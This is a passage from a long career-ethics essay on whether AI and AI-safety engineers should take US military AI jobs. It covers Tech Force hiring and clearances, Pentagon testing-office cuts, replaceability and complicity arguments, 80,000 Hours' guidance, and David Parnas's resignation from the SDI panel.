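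Uniformed jobs involve a much bigger commitment than civilian ones. Officers often owe several years of service, so one who comes to object to the work may not be able to resign as a civilian engineer could, and refusing a lawful order is a crime. The Army created a specialist field for AI and machine-learning officers at the end of 2025, and planned to fill it first with officers who were already serving.

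### Who can get in

The first barrier is citizenship. The jobs in the War Force advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's job site, are open only to US citizens and nationals, so even long-term permanent residents can't apply. About half of MATS's fellows are international, and most of those international fellows would be ineligible.

The second is the security clearance. War Force applicants must be eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and some other defence jobs require more. One vacancy for a software specialist requires random drug tests and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which the government restricts even among people with that clearance. Large debts, recent drug use or close ties to a foreign country can delay an application or cause it to fail. Cannabis use can count against an applicant even where state law allows it, because the drug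 is still illegal under federal law.

Veterans also have an advantage. Applicants for the War Force job take a general assessment and a coding test, then go through a résumé review and an interview. Among those who pass, OPM puts anyone with veterans' preference first and doesn't rank by score. A very good programmer who has never served could therefore rank behind a veteran who only just passed. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal program for approving cloud software, wrote publicly in August that this rule had made Tech Force hiring difficult. The post led to his temporary suspension, which is a bad sign for employees who want to criticise their employer.

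The War Force job pays less than jobs at the AI companies, at $125,776 to $197,200 a year according to MeriTalk. The top of that range is close to what an Anthropic fellow earns but far below the pay for a permanent safety job at the company. The War Force job pays at least 60% more than a place in the next MATS cohort. The appointment lasts two years, with a possible extension to four, and gives no right to another federal job afterwards.

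Most of the positions are in the Washington area. The advertisement didn't name the other locations, and it included a warning that applicants might not get the one they preferred. An applicant with a partner's job or a child's school to consider may want to ask about location at the interview, since an engineer attached to a military unit might have to work on its base.

Limits on publishing are harder to compare because they depend on the project. Cleared staff can't publish classified work and generally need approval to write about the rest, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to return to AI safety research. Returning to industry is easier. Tech Force partners promise to help create career paths for people who finish the program, and MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector and Microsoft among the partners, but not Anthropic.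 Those paths may well lead to ordinary product engineering.

### From application to first cleared day

This example shows how long the process can take for a US citizen with no clearance who applied to War Force on 6 July 2026. The dates up to August follow the advertisement's tentative schedule, and the later ones are estimates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2026 | She sends a two-page résumé and a questionnaire |
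| By 19 July | She finishes the general assessment, which takes up to two hours |
| Late July | She takes a 90-minute coding test |
| August | She has interviews, first for the shared list and then with the Pentagon |
| 31 August | The Pentagon selects her and starts the background check |
| 30 November | She starts work on unclassified tasks |
| 30 April 2027 | She gets a Top Secret clearance |

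The three months between selection and starting work are a guess based on earlier Tech Force hiring. Agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only about 60 were at work in June. The eight months for the clearance are based on the approximate time that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the checks, was reporting for Top Secret cases in early 2025. The agency was reducing its backlog, so the wait may be shorter now. A Secret clearance usually takes less time, and some people get a temporary clearance while the full check continues.

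On these assumptions, she waits almost ten months before she is cleared, and spends five months of a two-year appointment without access to classified work. If her unit won't let her start without a clearance, she also gets no Pentagon salary until the end of April. MATS's summer 2026 fellows waited about five months from the application deadline to the start of the program. For someone who needs an income soon, War Force is realistic only if they can keep their current job while they wait.

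### What the engineers would work on

The War Force advertisement lists duties that would suit almost any large software team, such as connecting systems, automating tests and evaluating new tools, with a note that the duties may differ by agency. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an independent analysis of the program, each agency's leaders decide on projects and assignments. Two people who answered the same advertisement could therefore do work with very different consequences.

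Logistics work can contribute to a war, even though it sounds like the most harmless of these jobs. Engineers on Advana, a platform that began as an accounting tool in 2021 and had more than 72,000 users by 2023, help staff find out what the Pentagon has bought, where it is and which units are ready to fight. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reports that Advana also helped US troops and their European partners track and deliver munitions to Ukraine. An engineer who is willing to help Ukraine defend itself might be proud of that, but a pacifist who chose logistics to avoid contributing to a war would have made a mistake.

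"Testing" can mean two different jobs. The War Force engineers might build automated tests that catch software bugs before a release, but they are not independent of the people who want to put the weapon into service. Staff in the Pentagon's test office are independent of those people. They judge whether a whole weapon works in realistic conditions, and report problems that its developers might prefer to ignore.

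Cyber defence is closer to civilian work. The software job that needs access to compartmented intelligence involves making sure that applications follow information-security rules and briefing senior generals and admirals. Protecting a personnel database from theft would be useful in any organisation, and many of the skills would transfer to protecting an AI company's models.

Intelligence jobs can be hard to enter from outside. One defence intelligence vacancy requires a clearance, drug tests, and a certificate in engineering and technical management from the system that trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff. Few people straight from a university or an AI safety course would have that certificate.

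Pentagon AI jobs range from accounting to targeting. The Pentagon has set up a team to design long-range "kill chains," the steps from finding a target to striking it. It announced the team together with OPM and will recruit through the Tech Force, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. More such jobs may follow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command this autumn, and that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

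An applicant who would refuse some work on moral grounds should therefore ask which unit she would join, what its software does, and whether the Pentagon could reassign her, though the Pentagon may not be bound by its answers. New staff serve a trial period, and in a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" on AI. He was talking about bureaucratic obstacles, but an employee who delays a project on ethical grounds could easily look like such an obstacle.

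Whether her refusal would change anything depends on her skills. If a generalist turns down a War Force job, the Pentagon can hire another candidate from its list, but specialists are harder to replace. In 2025 CDAO lost two of Advana's top architects and supporting staff, nearly 60% of its workers according to Defense One, and the platform's upgrade slipped repeatedly. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one official said. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction unfounded. If the officials are right, a few people who understand the Pentagon's data can speed up or delay a project, such as an audit or a war plan, by months.

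### A job that resembles safety work: Carnegie Mellon's Secure AI Lab

Some military-funded work looks a lot like AI safety research. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job board for people who want to do as much good as possible, lists engineering posts at the Secure AI Lab of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute alongside vacancies at AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tags the Carnegie Mellon posts "direct high impact on an important cause."

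The lab's engineers study adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. An attacker might put a printed pattern on a truck so that an image-recognition model labels it a bus. An engineer would reproduce the attack, train a model to resist it, measure how many attacks still succeed, and turn the best defence into a prototype for a government sponsor. The same research could also protect hospital scanners or driverless cars.

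In a military setting, though, the truck may be a target. A model that resists the trick makes an army less likely to bomb a bus by mistake and more likely to hit the truck. The work also includes "counter-AI" research, a term that often covers defeating an opponent's AI as well as protecting one's own. Readers can't tell from the board's label whether all this does more good than harm, because that depends on which systems the sponsors protect and how they use them.

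The posts are more accessible than a senior job at a safety organisation but aren't for beginners. The associate post asks for a bachelor's degree and three years' experience, a master's and one year, or a PhD. For the next level, the board lists a bachelor's and eight years, a master's and one year, or a PhD and two. Requiring more experience with a PhD than with a master's makes little sense, and the board says that AI wrote its summaries, so applicants should check the university's own advertisement.

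Both posts require staff who can get a Pentagon clearance and work on site five days a week, in Pittsburgh or Arlington, Virginia. These conditions rule out most foreigners and anyone who needs to work from home. The senior post involves leading research and mentoring other engineers, so there is room for promotion.

For an eligible applicant who mainly wants to make AI systems harder to attack, the lab is probably a better choice than War Force. She would know in advance what subject she'd be working on, though not how the work would be used, and the skills are directly relevant to AI security. She should ask how much of the lab's work is classified and how often its staff publish.

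### Whether insiders can make the Pentagon more careful

Some people would take a military job because they worry about military AI and hope to catch a dangerous fault or persuade a commander to wait for better tests. The Pentagon has had offices for this purpose. The best documented is its independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's figures show a larger cut, from 126 civilian posts to 30, because it counted all authorised posts, including empty ones. Hegseth also gave the office seven days to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the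 law didn't require, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

The office recovered slightly, to 45 positions by September 2025. But the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some removals had legitimate reasons, such as finished tests and cancelled programs. Even so, the remaining staff had more to do, with almost four programs per position, up from about two before the cuts, not counting the lost contractors.

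Staff told GAO that they now had to assess weapons outside their expertise and lacked specialists in electronic warfare. The office also covered only 15 of roughly 110 programs using a faster route for developing weapons. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It didn't identify a case where this had happened, and the armed services' own test teams still test new weapons despite the cuts.

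The public can no longer easily check the office's work, because by August 2026 the Pentagon had restricted the office's annual reports to people with a Pentagon identity card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of US weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That risk is real, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding reports that had been public for years and that anyone could have copied. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived them. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, since the law requires the Pentagon to publish the reports.

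Much less is public about the staff who worked on responsible AI. CDAO's organisation chart still showed a Responsible AI unit in February 2025 (CDAO, 2025). In the following months the office lost its acting deputy for acquisition and assurance, among others. The unit may have survived her departure, though its place on the chart doesn't show that it had any influence. But in his speech about speeding up AI, Hegseth included "test and evaluation" in a list of barriers that the Pentagon was "blowing up."

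The office for reducing civilian harm was also an early target. The Pentagon set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence under President Biden to study why its operations killed civilians and how to prevent it. In March 2025, news organisations reported plans to close the centre, even though Congress had established it in law. A legal mandate can keep an office open without protecting most of its staff, as happened at the test office.

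Someone who joined one of these offices in 2024 could have done excellent work and still lost her job or her influence a year later. This is a strong reason not to base a career on the hope of reforming the Pentagon from a junior post. It is a weaker reason not to take a testing job now, because so few testers are left that one more competent person might catch a fault everyone else would miss. Anyone taking such a job would need savings and a plan in case they lost it in the next reorganisation.

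### How willing AI researchers are to do military work

People's willingness to do military work depends heavily on the task. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed US AI professionals for CSET in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*. Even then, most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, contrary to the common picture of an AI industry united against the military. They were more willing when the project had a humanitarian use.

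In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences whether they would object to other researchers doing various kinds of military work. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Far fewer opposed work on logistics. Someone who answers yes to a general question about working with the Pentagon could easily still oppose work on weapons.

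Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have moved opinions in both directions. The recent hiring figures can't replace the surveys, because the 500 people in the Tech Force work across the government and include many who may never have considered a military job.

If engineers still object to some military tasks more than others, the effect of refusing a job depends on the task. The Pentagon can easily replace an engineer who turns down a logistics job, since few of her colleagues object to that work. It would have more trouble replacing one who refuses to build an autonomous weapon, because more of her colleagues would refuse too. But the effect is probably smaller than the surveys suggest. War Force openly tells applicants that it wants a more lethal military, so the people who object most strongly are unlikely to apply.

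### Military AI jobs outside the United States

Europeans who can't work for the Pentagon can apply to defence companies in Europe. One of the best known is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It began with software for armed forces and now also makes attack drones, some of them for Ukraine. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in tests. Helsing says it works only with democracies. That rules out some customers, but an engineer still can't know what a democratic government will do with a drone, or who will govern that country in ten years. Citizenship and clearance rules vary by job and country. An employee in Germany who changes her mind can leave after a notice period and could probably find other software work quickly.

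In some countries, people can't safely refuse or leave military work. Russia passed a law in July 2022 that stops companies from refusing military contracts and lets the government make their staff work nights and holidays. In China, people who leave jobs involving state secrets face temporary restrictions on new employment and foreign travel. North Korea assigns people to jobs, and anyone who tries to escape abroad risks severe punishment for herself and her family. Advice to take a military job and resign if it becomes objectionable is useless to people in this position. A Chinese or Russian student who can still choose a speciality or employer has more freedom before she takes a secret post than she ever will afterwards.

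## The moral argument: Bernard Williams's chemist and David Parnas's resignation

An engineer who is free to turn down a military job still has to decide whether she should. Philosophers often discuss this question using Bernard Williams's fictional example of George, an unemployed chemist. The computer scientist David Parnas faced a real version of it in 1985, when he resigned from a well-paid position on a missile-defence panel.

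### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A critique of utilitarianism*, Williams (1973) used the story of George, a chemist, to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever has the best overall consequences. George has just finished his PhD, and poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says no because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on it either, but the laboratory will carry on without George, and George's rival for the job is an enthusiast who would push the research ahead faster.

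On a simple count of consequences, George should accept the job. His family gets an income and the research goes more slowly. The only obvious harm is his own distress, which is small compared with what a new nerve agent could do.

Williams thought this count left out two things. One is the difference between what George does and what other people do. A utilitarian holds George responsible for anything he could have prevented, including his rival finishing a weapon a year early because George stayed at home. Williams called this "negative responsibility" and thought it made people responsible for too much, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains.

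The other is integrity, by which Williams meant living by one's deepest commitments. Opposition to these weapons is part of who George is, but in the count it becomes an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the other effects. The count also has the odd result that the more ruthless the rival, the stronger George's duty to do what he most abhors. Someone who accepted that reasoning would have to drop any commitment as soon as other people's plans changed the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work was an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values in this way.

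A utilitarian can try to justify George's refusal by counting the remote effects of taking the job. George might be so miserable that he falls ill, or his example might lead other chemists into the field. Williams didn't think this helped much. If taking the job is right, George's misery is a mistake that he ought to get over, and it would be strange to let that mistake decide whether he takes the job.

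Williams accepted that consequences should sometimes decide what a person does. In his companion story, a traveller, Jim, can save 19 captives by shooting one man who will die whatever Jim does. Williams supposed that Jim probably should shoot, and objected only that utilitarians find the decision too easy. The difference from George's case that matters for real jobs is that Jim would see 19 people freed that afternoon, while George would slow a weapons program somewhat over many years and might never learn whether his presence had any effect.

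Integrity is a limited guide, though, because the rival who believes in chemical weapons has it too, and his sincerity doesn't make the weapons any better. Integrity can explain why it matters to George that he would be the one doing the work, but deciding which commitments deserve respect requires an argument about the weapons themselves. That argument is easy to make against chemical weapons, which nearly every country has since banned, and much harder to make against a system that shoots down drones over a city.

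### "Someone else would do it anyway"

The older chemist's reply to George is an argument from replaceability. The philosopher MacAskill, who helped found 80,000 Hours, carefully defends it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a charity doctor named Sophie who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie's real contribution is one life a week. She might do much more good by taking a high-paying job and donating most of her salary, since whoever took that job in her place would probably donate very little.

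MacAskill extends this to careers he considers "morally controversial", including the arms industry. He argues that if Sophie does no more harm in such a job than her replacement would have, her victims may be no worse off, while the people who receive her donations are better off. He allows that she may change who gets hurt, but even then he thinks the job can be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and the benefit is much larger.

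This argument does less to justify weapons engineering than it may seem to. It is about donors, and an engineer who spends her salary on herself can claim only that she does less harm than whoever would otherwise have the job. Some military work is also meant to do harm. A warhead is designed to destroy what it hits, whereas a warmer climate is a side effect of an oil engineer's work.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but denies that most people are in his position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the job on offer. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake, as when a climate campaigner refuses an oil job that would let her pay for far more climate work. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm and hated it, but used the money to support Karl Marx. His case is a good reply to anyone who thinks integrity always means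 keeping away from what one opposes. But capitalism hardly depended on Engels's firm, whereas George would be helping to make what he objects to.

Whether George's presence would reduce the harm depends on a number that the older chemist takes for granted. Suppose George would do 80 units of harm in the post and his rival 100, and that the post would stay empty with probability *p* if George declined. By accepting, George adds

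80 − (1 − *p*) × 100

| Chance that the post stays empty | Expected harm if George declines | Harm he adds by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −20 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 |

In Williams's story a rival is ready to take the job, so *p*, the chance that the post stays empty, is zero, and George reduces the expected harm by 20 units if he accepts. If *p* is 20%, accepting makes no difference, and if it is 40%, accepting adds 20 units. The excuse that someone else would do the work is therefore weaker when talent is scarce, because the post is more likely to stay empty.

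In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often doesn't fill it at all. At the Pentagon, *p* is probably close to zero for a generalist and much higher for a specialist like the Advana architects, so the specialist has the least right to say that her choice makes no difference. But if her task is to find faults that would kill civilians, a high *p* also means her work does more good than a generalist's would.

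The figure of 80 is as doubtful as *p*. The break-even chance of an empty post is one minus the ratio of George's harm to his rival's, so if George is as effective as his rival, he adds harm if there is any chance of an empty post. Employers also usually make the first offer to the person they think will do the job best. If George were the better chemist and did 120 units of harm, he would add 20 even if the rival were certain to take the job if he refused.

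To keep his harm down to 80, he would have to work slowly or badly on purpose. Oskar Schindler, another of MacAskill's examples, deliberately ran munitions factories inefficiently for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers. Schindler was in charge of his factories, but a junior engineer whose colleagues review her code couldn't keep this up for long, and she could go to prison for deliberately damaging a military system.

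If George accepts, the rival will also have to look for other work. Suppose he has a 30% chance of finding another weapons job, where he would do the same 100 units of harm. The expected total is then 110 units, 80 from George and 30 from the rival, compared with 100 if George declines. But the rival may only take a job that would have gone to a third chemist who is just as eager, in which case most of the extra 30 would have happened anyway. *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012) calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect." Nobody can trace such a chain very far, which is one reason to distrust precise claims about replaceability.

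In 2015, Todd apologised on behalf of 80,000 Hours for having presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He pointed out that even if half of a great deal of harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot. He added that many moral theories forbid harming someone even when another person is about to do them the same harm. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him.

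### Sharing in what a group does

The hitman is a problem for MacAskill too, because his own argument seems to permit becoming one. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, objects that replaceability by itself sets no limit and could excuse anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill rules out such "reprehensible" careers partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to pursue one and because it would damage the reputation of people who give. The post replies that people who think well of themselves commit terrible crimes all the time, citing Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord who built houses and schools.

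The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in a comment on the post, suggested a better way to distinguish reprehensible careers from controversial ones. Reprehensible careers, he proposed, involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. Controversial careers do harm only indirectly, through a system that would work much the same without any one employee, so replaceability can count when judging them.

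The Uehiro writer answered with the example of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison. Each could truthfully say that his own dose wasn't lethal, but together the doses kill the victim, and all ten hitmen have plainly taken part in a murder. Philosophers call this problem complicity. Christopher Kutz, for example, argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if their own part makes no difference to the outcome.

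Software teams look a lot like the ten hitmen. One engineer cleans the images, another trains the model, a third builds the screen on which an officer approves a strike, and each could say that someone else made the decision. On Kutz's view, that wouldn't excuse them if the strikes were wrong and they knew what they were helping to do. The blame would still vary, because without some scale of involvement every taxpayer would be complicit. An engineer who tunes the targeting model would bear more of it than one who maintains the payroll system, since the first is closer to the killing and probably knows more about it.

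But people can be complicit only in an act that is wrong. The ten hitmen are guilty because murder is wrong, but if the engineers' software helps to stop an invasion, they share in something good. The complicity argument therefore rebuts the excuse that one person makes no difference, but it doesn't establish whether the military's work is wrong.

### The case for defence work

People who build weapons often believe that the work is right, and some of their best arguments come from David Parnas, who refused to build one. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), an interview about his resignation, he said that force is legitimate against those who use or threaten it to impose their will on others. He agreed with Einstein that in some circumstances refusing to work on weapons may hand the world to its worst enemies.

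The argument from just defence is hard to reject for anyone who isn't a pacifist. If Ukrainians were right to resist Russia's invasion, somebody was right to make the weapons they used. A person who accepts this can still decide that another career suits her better, just as she can approve of surgery without becoming a surgeon, but she can't consistently say that everyone who makes weapons does wrong.

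A weapon may do the most good by deterring an attack, without ever being fired. Suppose, using invented figures, that an air-defence system lowers the yearly chance of an invasion from 2% to 1%, and that an invasion would kill 100,000 people. The system then saves 1,000 lives a year on average. If 5,000 people build and run it, each person's average share is one life every five years, which is more than most software jobs can offer. But the result depends heavily on how the other side reacts. If the neighbouring country takes the system as preparation for an attack, and the chance of war rises from 2% to 3%, the system costs 1,000 lives a year on average. Parnas worried about this kind of reaction to missile defence, which he expected to provoke new countermeasures and more nuclear weapons.

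A third argument is that elected governments, rather than engineers, should decide military policy. In a democracy, voters choose the people who control the armed forces, and can remove them. If engineers withheld their skills from every policy they disliked, elected governments would need the consent of a small and well-paid profession. Refusals would also weaken democracies more than dictatorships, since a Russian or Chinese engineer in secret work may not be free to refuse. This is a good reason for an engineer not to sabotage a policy she dislikes or assume that her judgement is better than everyone else's, but it doesn't oblige her to apply for military work. Voters can't assess programs that the government keeps secret, and a weapon may outlast the government that ordered it by decades.

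Finally, better systems could kill fewer civilians. Parnas said he would call it "good" to develop weapons precise enough to strike armed forces without hurting others. Suppose an older bomb kills ten bystanders per strike and a new guided one kills two. Over 100 strikes, bystander deaths fall from 1,000 to 200. But a commander who has the safer weapon may approve targets she would once have rejected. If the number of strikes rose to 500, bystander deaths would return to 1,000. Precision saves lives only if something such as law, orders or a shortage of targets limits the number of strikes. Parnas thought political limits on the use of weapons mattered more than the weapons.

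In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the Australian philosopher John Forge argues that weapons research, even for defence, is wrong and cannot be justified, because it creates new means of harming people. A researcher may intend her design only for defence, but it will outlast the war she had in mind, and she has no say in who uses it later. This argument applies especially to software, which can be copied almost effortlessly. It is most convincing for a new kind of weapon that other countries will imitate. It is less convincing for missile defence, since many of the copies will protect people too, although a good defence can also embolden an aggressor. Refusing to do weapons research also leads to people being harmed if the other side continues it.

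I think the defence case defeats a blanket rule against military work. But it supports only particular jobs, and War Force applicants, for example, can't be sure which job they would get.

### 80,000 Hours' rules for harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, gives practical advice that is noticeably more cautious than his earlier paper. It advises that, in the vast majority of cases, people shouldn't take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater.

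The first of five reasons 80,000 Hours gives is that the job may violate people's rights. Almost nobody thinks a surgeon may kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and a harmful job can involve a similar trade-off.

The second is hidden harm. A bad job can damage a person's reputation, character and motivation, teach her skills that are useful only in a shrinking industry, and make it more acceptable for others to follow her. The worry about a shrinking industry is weak for military AI, which is growing, but the worry about character is more serious. Parnas said that young people often joined the US defence establishment to keep their country safe, then found themselves in a culture where people worked mainly to advance their organisation and their own careers.

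Third, people tend to overestimate the good they will do. Someone who roughly estimates how much good she would do in each of ten jobs, then picks the job with the highest estimate, will probably pick one she overestimated. She should be especially wary if she also gains from the mistake, as would an engineer who takes a well-paid job at the Pentagon planning to make it more careful.

The fourth reason is that her moral theory might be wrong. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Nearly 26% chose deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Even a convinced consequentialist should therefore allow that she may be mistaken, and respecting other people's rules will make it easier to work with them. In defence work, however, moral uncertainty could also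 count against refusing, because there may be a duty to help protect innocent people from attack.

The last of the five reasons is that there is often a similar job that does almost as much good without the harm. For many people considering a military AI job, this reason is the most important, and it doesn't depend on a theory of war. An engineer who wants to learn security, for example, can learn it at a bank. The reason is weaker for someone who wants to defend her country, because a bank job wouldn't let her do that.

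80,000 Hours also suggests, from a rough impression of the philosophical literature, that many people would accept serious harm if the benefits outweighed it by 100 to 1. Those who lean towards consequentialism might accept 10 to 1, while those with stricter views might want more than 1,000 to 1. If the harm is only a side effect, between 2 and 5 to 1 may be enough. Below 100 to 1, an applicant should usually decline if she would be harming people as a means to her goal, if they do not consent, or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

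An engineer who works on software that identifies targets might expect it to prevent eight civilian deaths over its lifetime, by catching mistakes, and to cause two that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That ratio of 4 to 1 is far below 100 to 1, but it falls within the lower range if the two deaths are side effects, as they would be if everyone involved was trying to avoid them. But the two civilians never consented. Taken literally, the question about consent would rule out nearly every combat system, and even bombing in a just war, which 80,000 Hours itself uses as an example of permissible harm. 80,000 Hours does say that the answer depends on the situation, so the engineer can't decide from the checklist alone. Her estimates are also uncertain, and 80,000 Hours says that such uncertainty calls for significantly more caution.

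80,000 Hours lists weapons development among the jobs that probably do too much harm, although it warns that the list isn't based on thorough research. It makes an exception for emergencies, with Schindler as the extreme case, and is more open to careers in national security. People in those careers can't be sure they'll never do serious harm, but they may be able to prevent a great deal of it, and US security agencies have a large influence on how AI develops. A policy official's work to prevent an AI accident could therefore be well justified under these rules, while an engineer's work on a new missile probably wouldn't be.

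80,000 Hours mainly advises people considering joining a harmful industry to reform it to be cautious and talk to outsiders first. Its example is someone who works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. This might be justified if the expected benefit is around 100 times the harm, and it is easier to defend if her own job doesn't hurt the animals. By that standard, a post in the Pentagon's test office is easier to justify than one on a weapons team. The farm worker also plans to leave after a year, while a weapons engineer who hopes to gain influence one day has no end date. It would be sensible for the engineer to set one and tell a friend.

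*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, a post for people who take high-paying jobs in order to donate, offers a simpler rule. It advises against work that is illegal, or that would be illegal if the public knew what the worker was really doing. The first half would rule out George's job today in almost any country, but very little military AI work. The second half is more useful in a secret program. An engineer can ask herself whether voters would ban her project if they could read its files, though she risks assuming that they agree with her.

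### Why David Parnas left the missile-defence panel

Parnas did not oppose the military. He began advising the US Navy in the early 1970s, and from 1978 he led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon-delivery software of a fighter jet. The Navy had first asked him to review a new computer design. He thought it was inept and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in a campaign against it. They took several years to convince senior officers that the design was a waste of money, because contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to it. The campaign is an example of an insider stopping a bad military project, though the project failed on technical grounds.

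In May 1985, the Pentagon invited David Parnas to help with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. President Reagan wanted a system that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" by destroying them in flight. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, Parnas (1987) recalled being told that SDI was a way out of the arms race. Each member of his panel was to be paid $1,000 a day to advise on the computers that would manage the battle. He resigned on 28 June, after two weeks of writing papers on the problems the panel would have to solve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office.

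Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and work out the rest. But software can work perfectly in one state and fail completely in the next, and it has far too many states to test. A program with just 40 independent on-off settings has about a trillion combinations, which would take 13 days to check at a million a second. With 60 settings, the check would take more than 36,000 years.

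Programmers normally get around this by releasing a program, seeing it fail and repairing it. Parnas wrote that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to correct software, and that debugging notes were still on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI couldn't work this way. Its builders wouldn't know in advance how Soviet warheads and decoys behaved, since the Soviet Union could change them, and could never run a realistic test. The battle would be over before anyone could repair the program.

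Parnas also distrusted the artificial intelligence of his day. Much of it consisted of rules of thumb that programmers had collected from human experts, with a new rule added whenever the old ones failed. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary software, because nobody could tell when they would break down. Today's AI models learn from data, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly, but his question about how anyone could test a system before the one battle that mattered still does.

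In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that the United States could give up nuclear deterrence only if it trusted SDI, and that it could never trust software that nobody had been able to prove in use. The United States would therefore keep its nuclear weapons, and the program would have failed to do what Reagan had promised, though Parnas never claimed that it would shoot down nothing.

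### What his critics answered

Some critics said that Parnas had been hasty. The panel existed to explore difficult problems, and he had left after a few weeks. Charles Seitz, a member who stayed, told the Los Angeles Times that he wasn't convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. In the draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), computer scientists accused the program's opponents of wishful thinking.

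Seitz made a fuller reply that year in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argued that the design of the whole system mattered more than the programming methods, and that dividing the battle among many units in a clear hierarchy would make each unit simple enough to build and test. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article for teachers of computer ethics, concludes that Parnas won on the narrow technical question. Seitz explained how to build the system, but not how anyone could know that it would work against an enemy trying to fool it.

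The early tests didn't settle the matter. Bowyer cites a count of 20 attempts over 15 years to hit a target directly with an interceptor. Six succeeded, and none of the targets had tried to evade the interceptor. Missile defences have since shot down real missiles in several wars, which is evidence that the whole idea isn't hopeless. But these systems faced far smaller attacks than the one Reagan wanted to stop, and their operators could learn from one night's failures before the next attack.

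A different reply was that SDI could be worth having even if Parnas was right. Some of Reagan's supporters believe that trying to keep up with it helped bring down the Soviet Union. In 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that even a faulty missile defence would make an enemy hesitate. These are reasonable arguments for deterrence, but they don't fully answer Parnas. He objected to telling the public that the shield would end the nuclear threat, and that claim would still have been misleading if the shield's main use was to worry Moscow.

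### Which military work he would accept

Several colleagues told Parnas they knew that nobody could build the software, but thought the program should continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to take the public's money on those terms. He also doubted that the research would be good, since in his experience the officials who chose military software projects often didn't understand what they were buying. The honesty objection depends on researchers knowing that a project can't do what its sponsor promises, so it is much weaker against a project with a modest, achievable aim. This matters to the dispute over AICRAFT, an alignment project that the Pentagon's research agency paid for.

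In 1985, Parnas stressed that he had no objection to weapons development in general, but two years later he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, because they inevitably kill innocent people. He also no longer wanted US military contracts, even for reasonable weapons, because he thought the United States was likely to misuse them. He would consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada more secure, and he admired Switzerland, whose forces threatened only invaders. He admitted that refusing some weapons and accepting others might look inconsistent.

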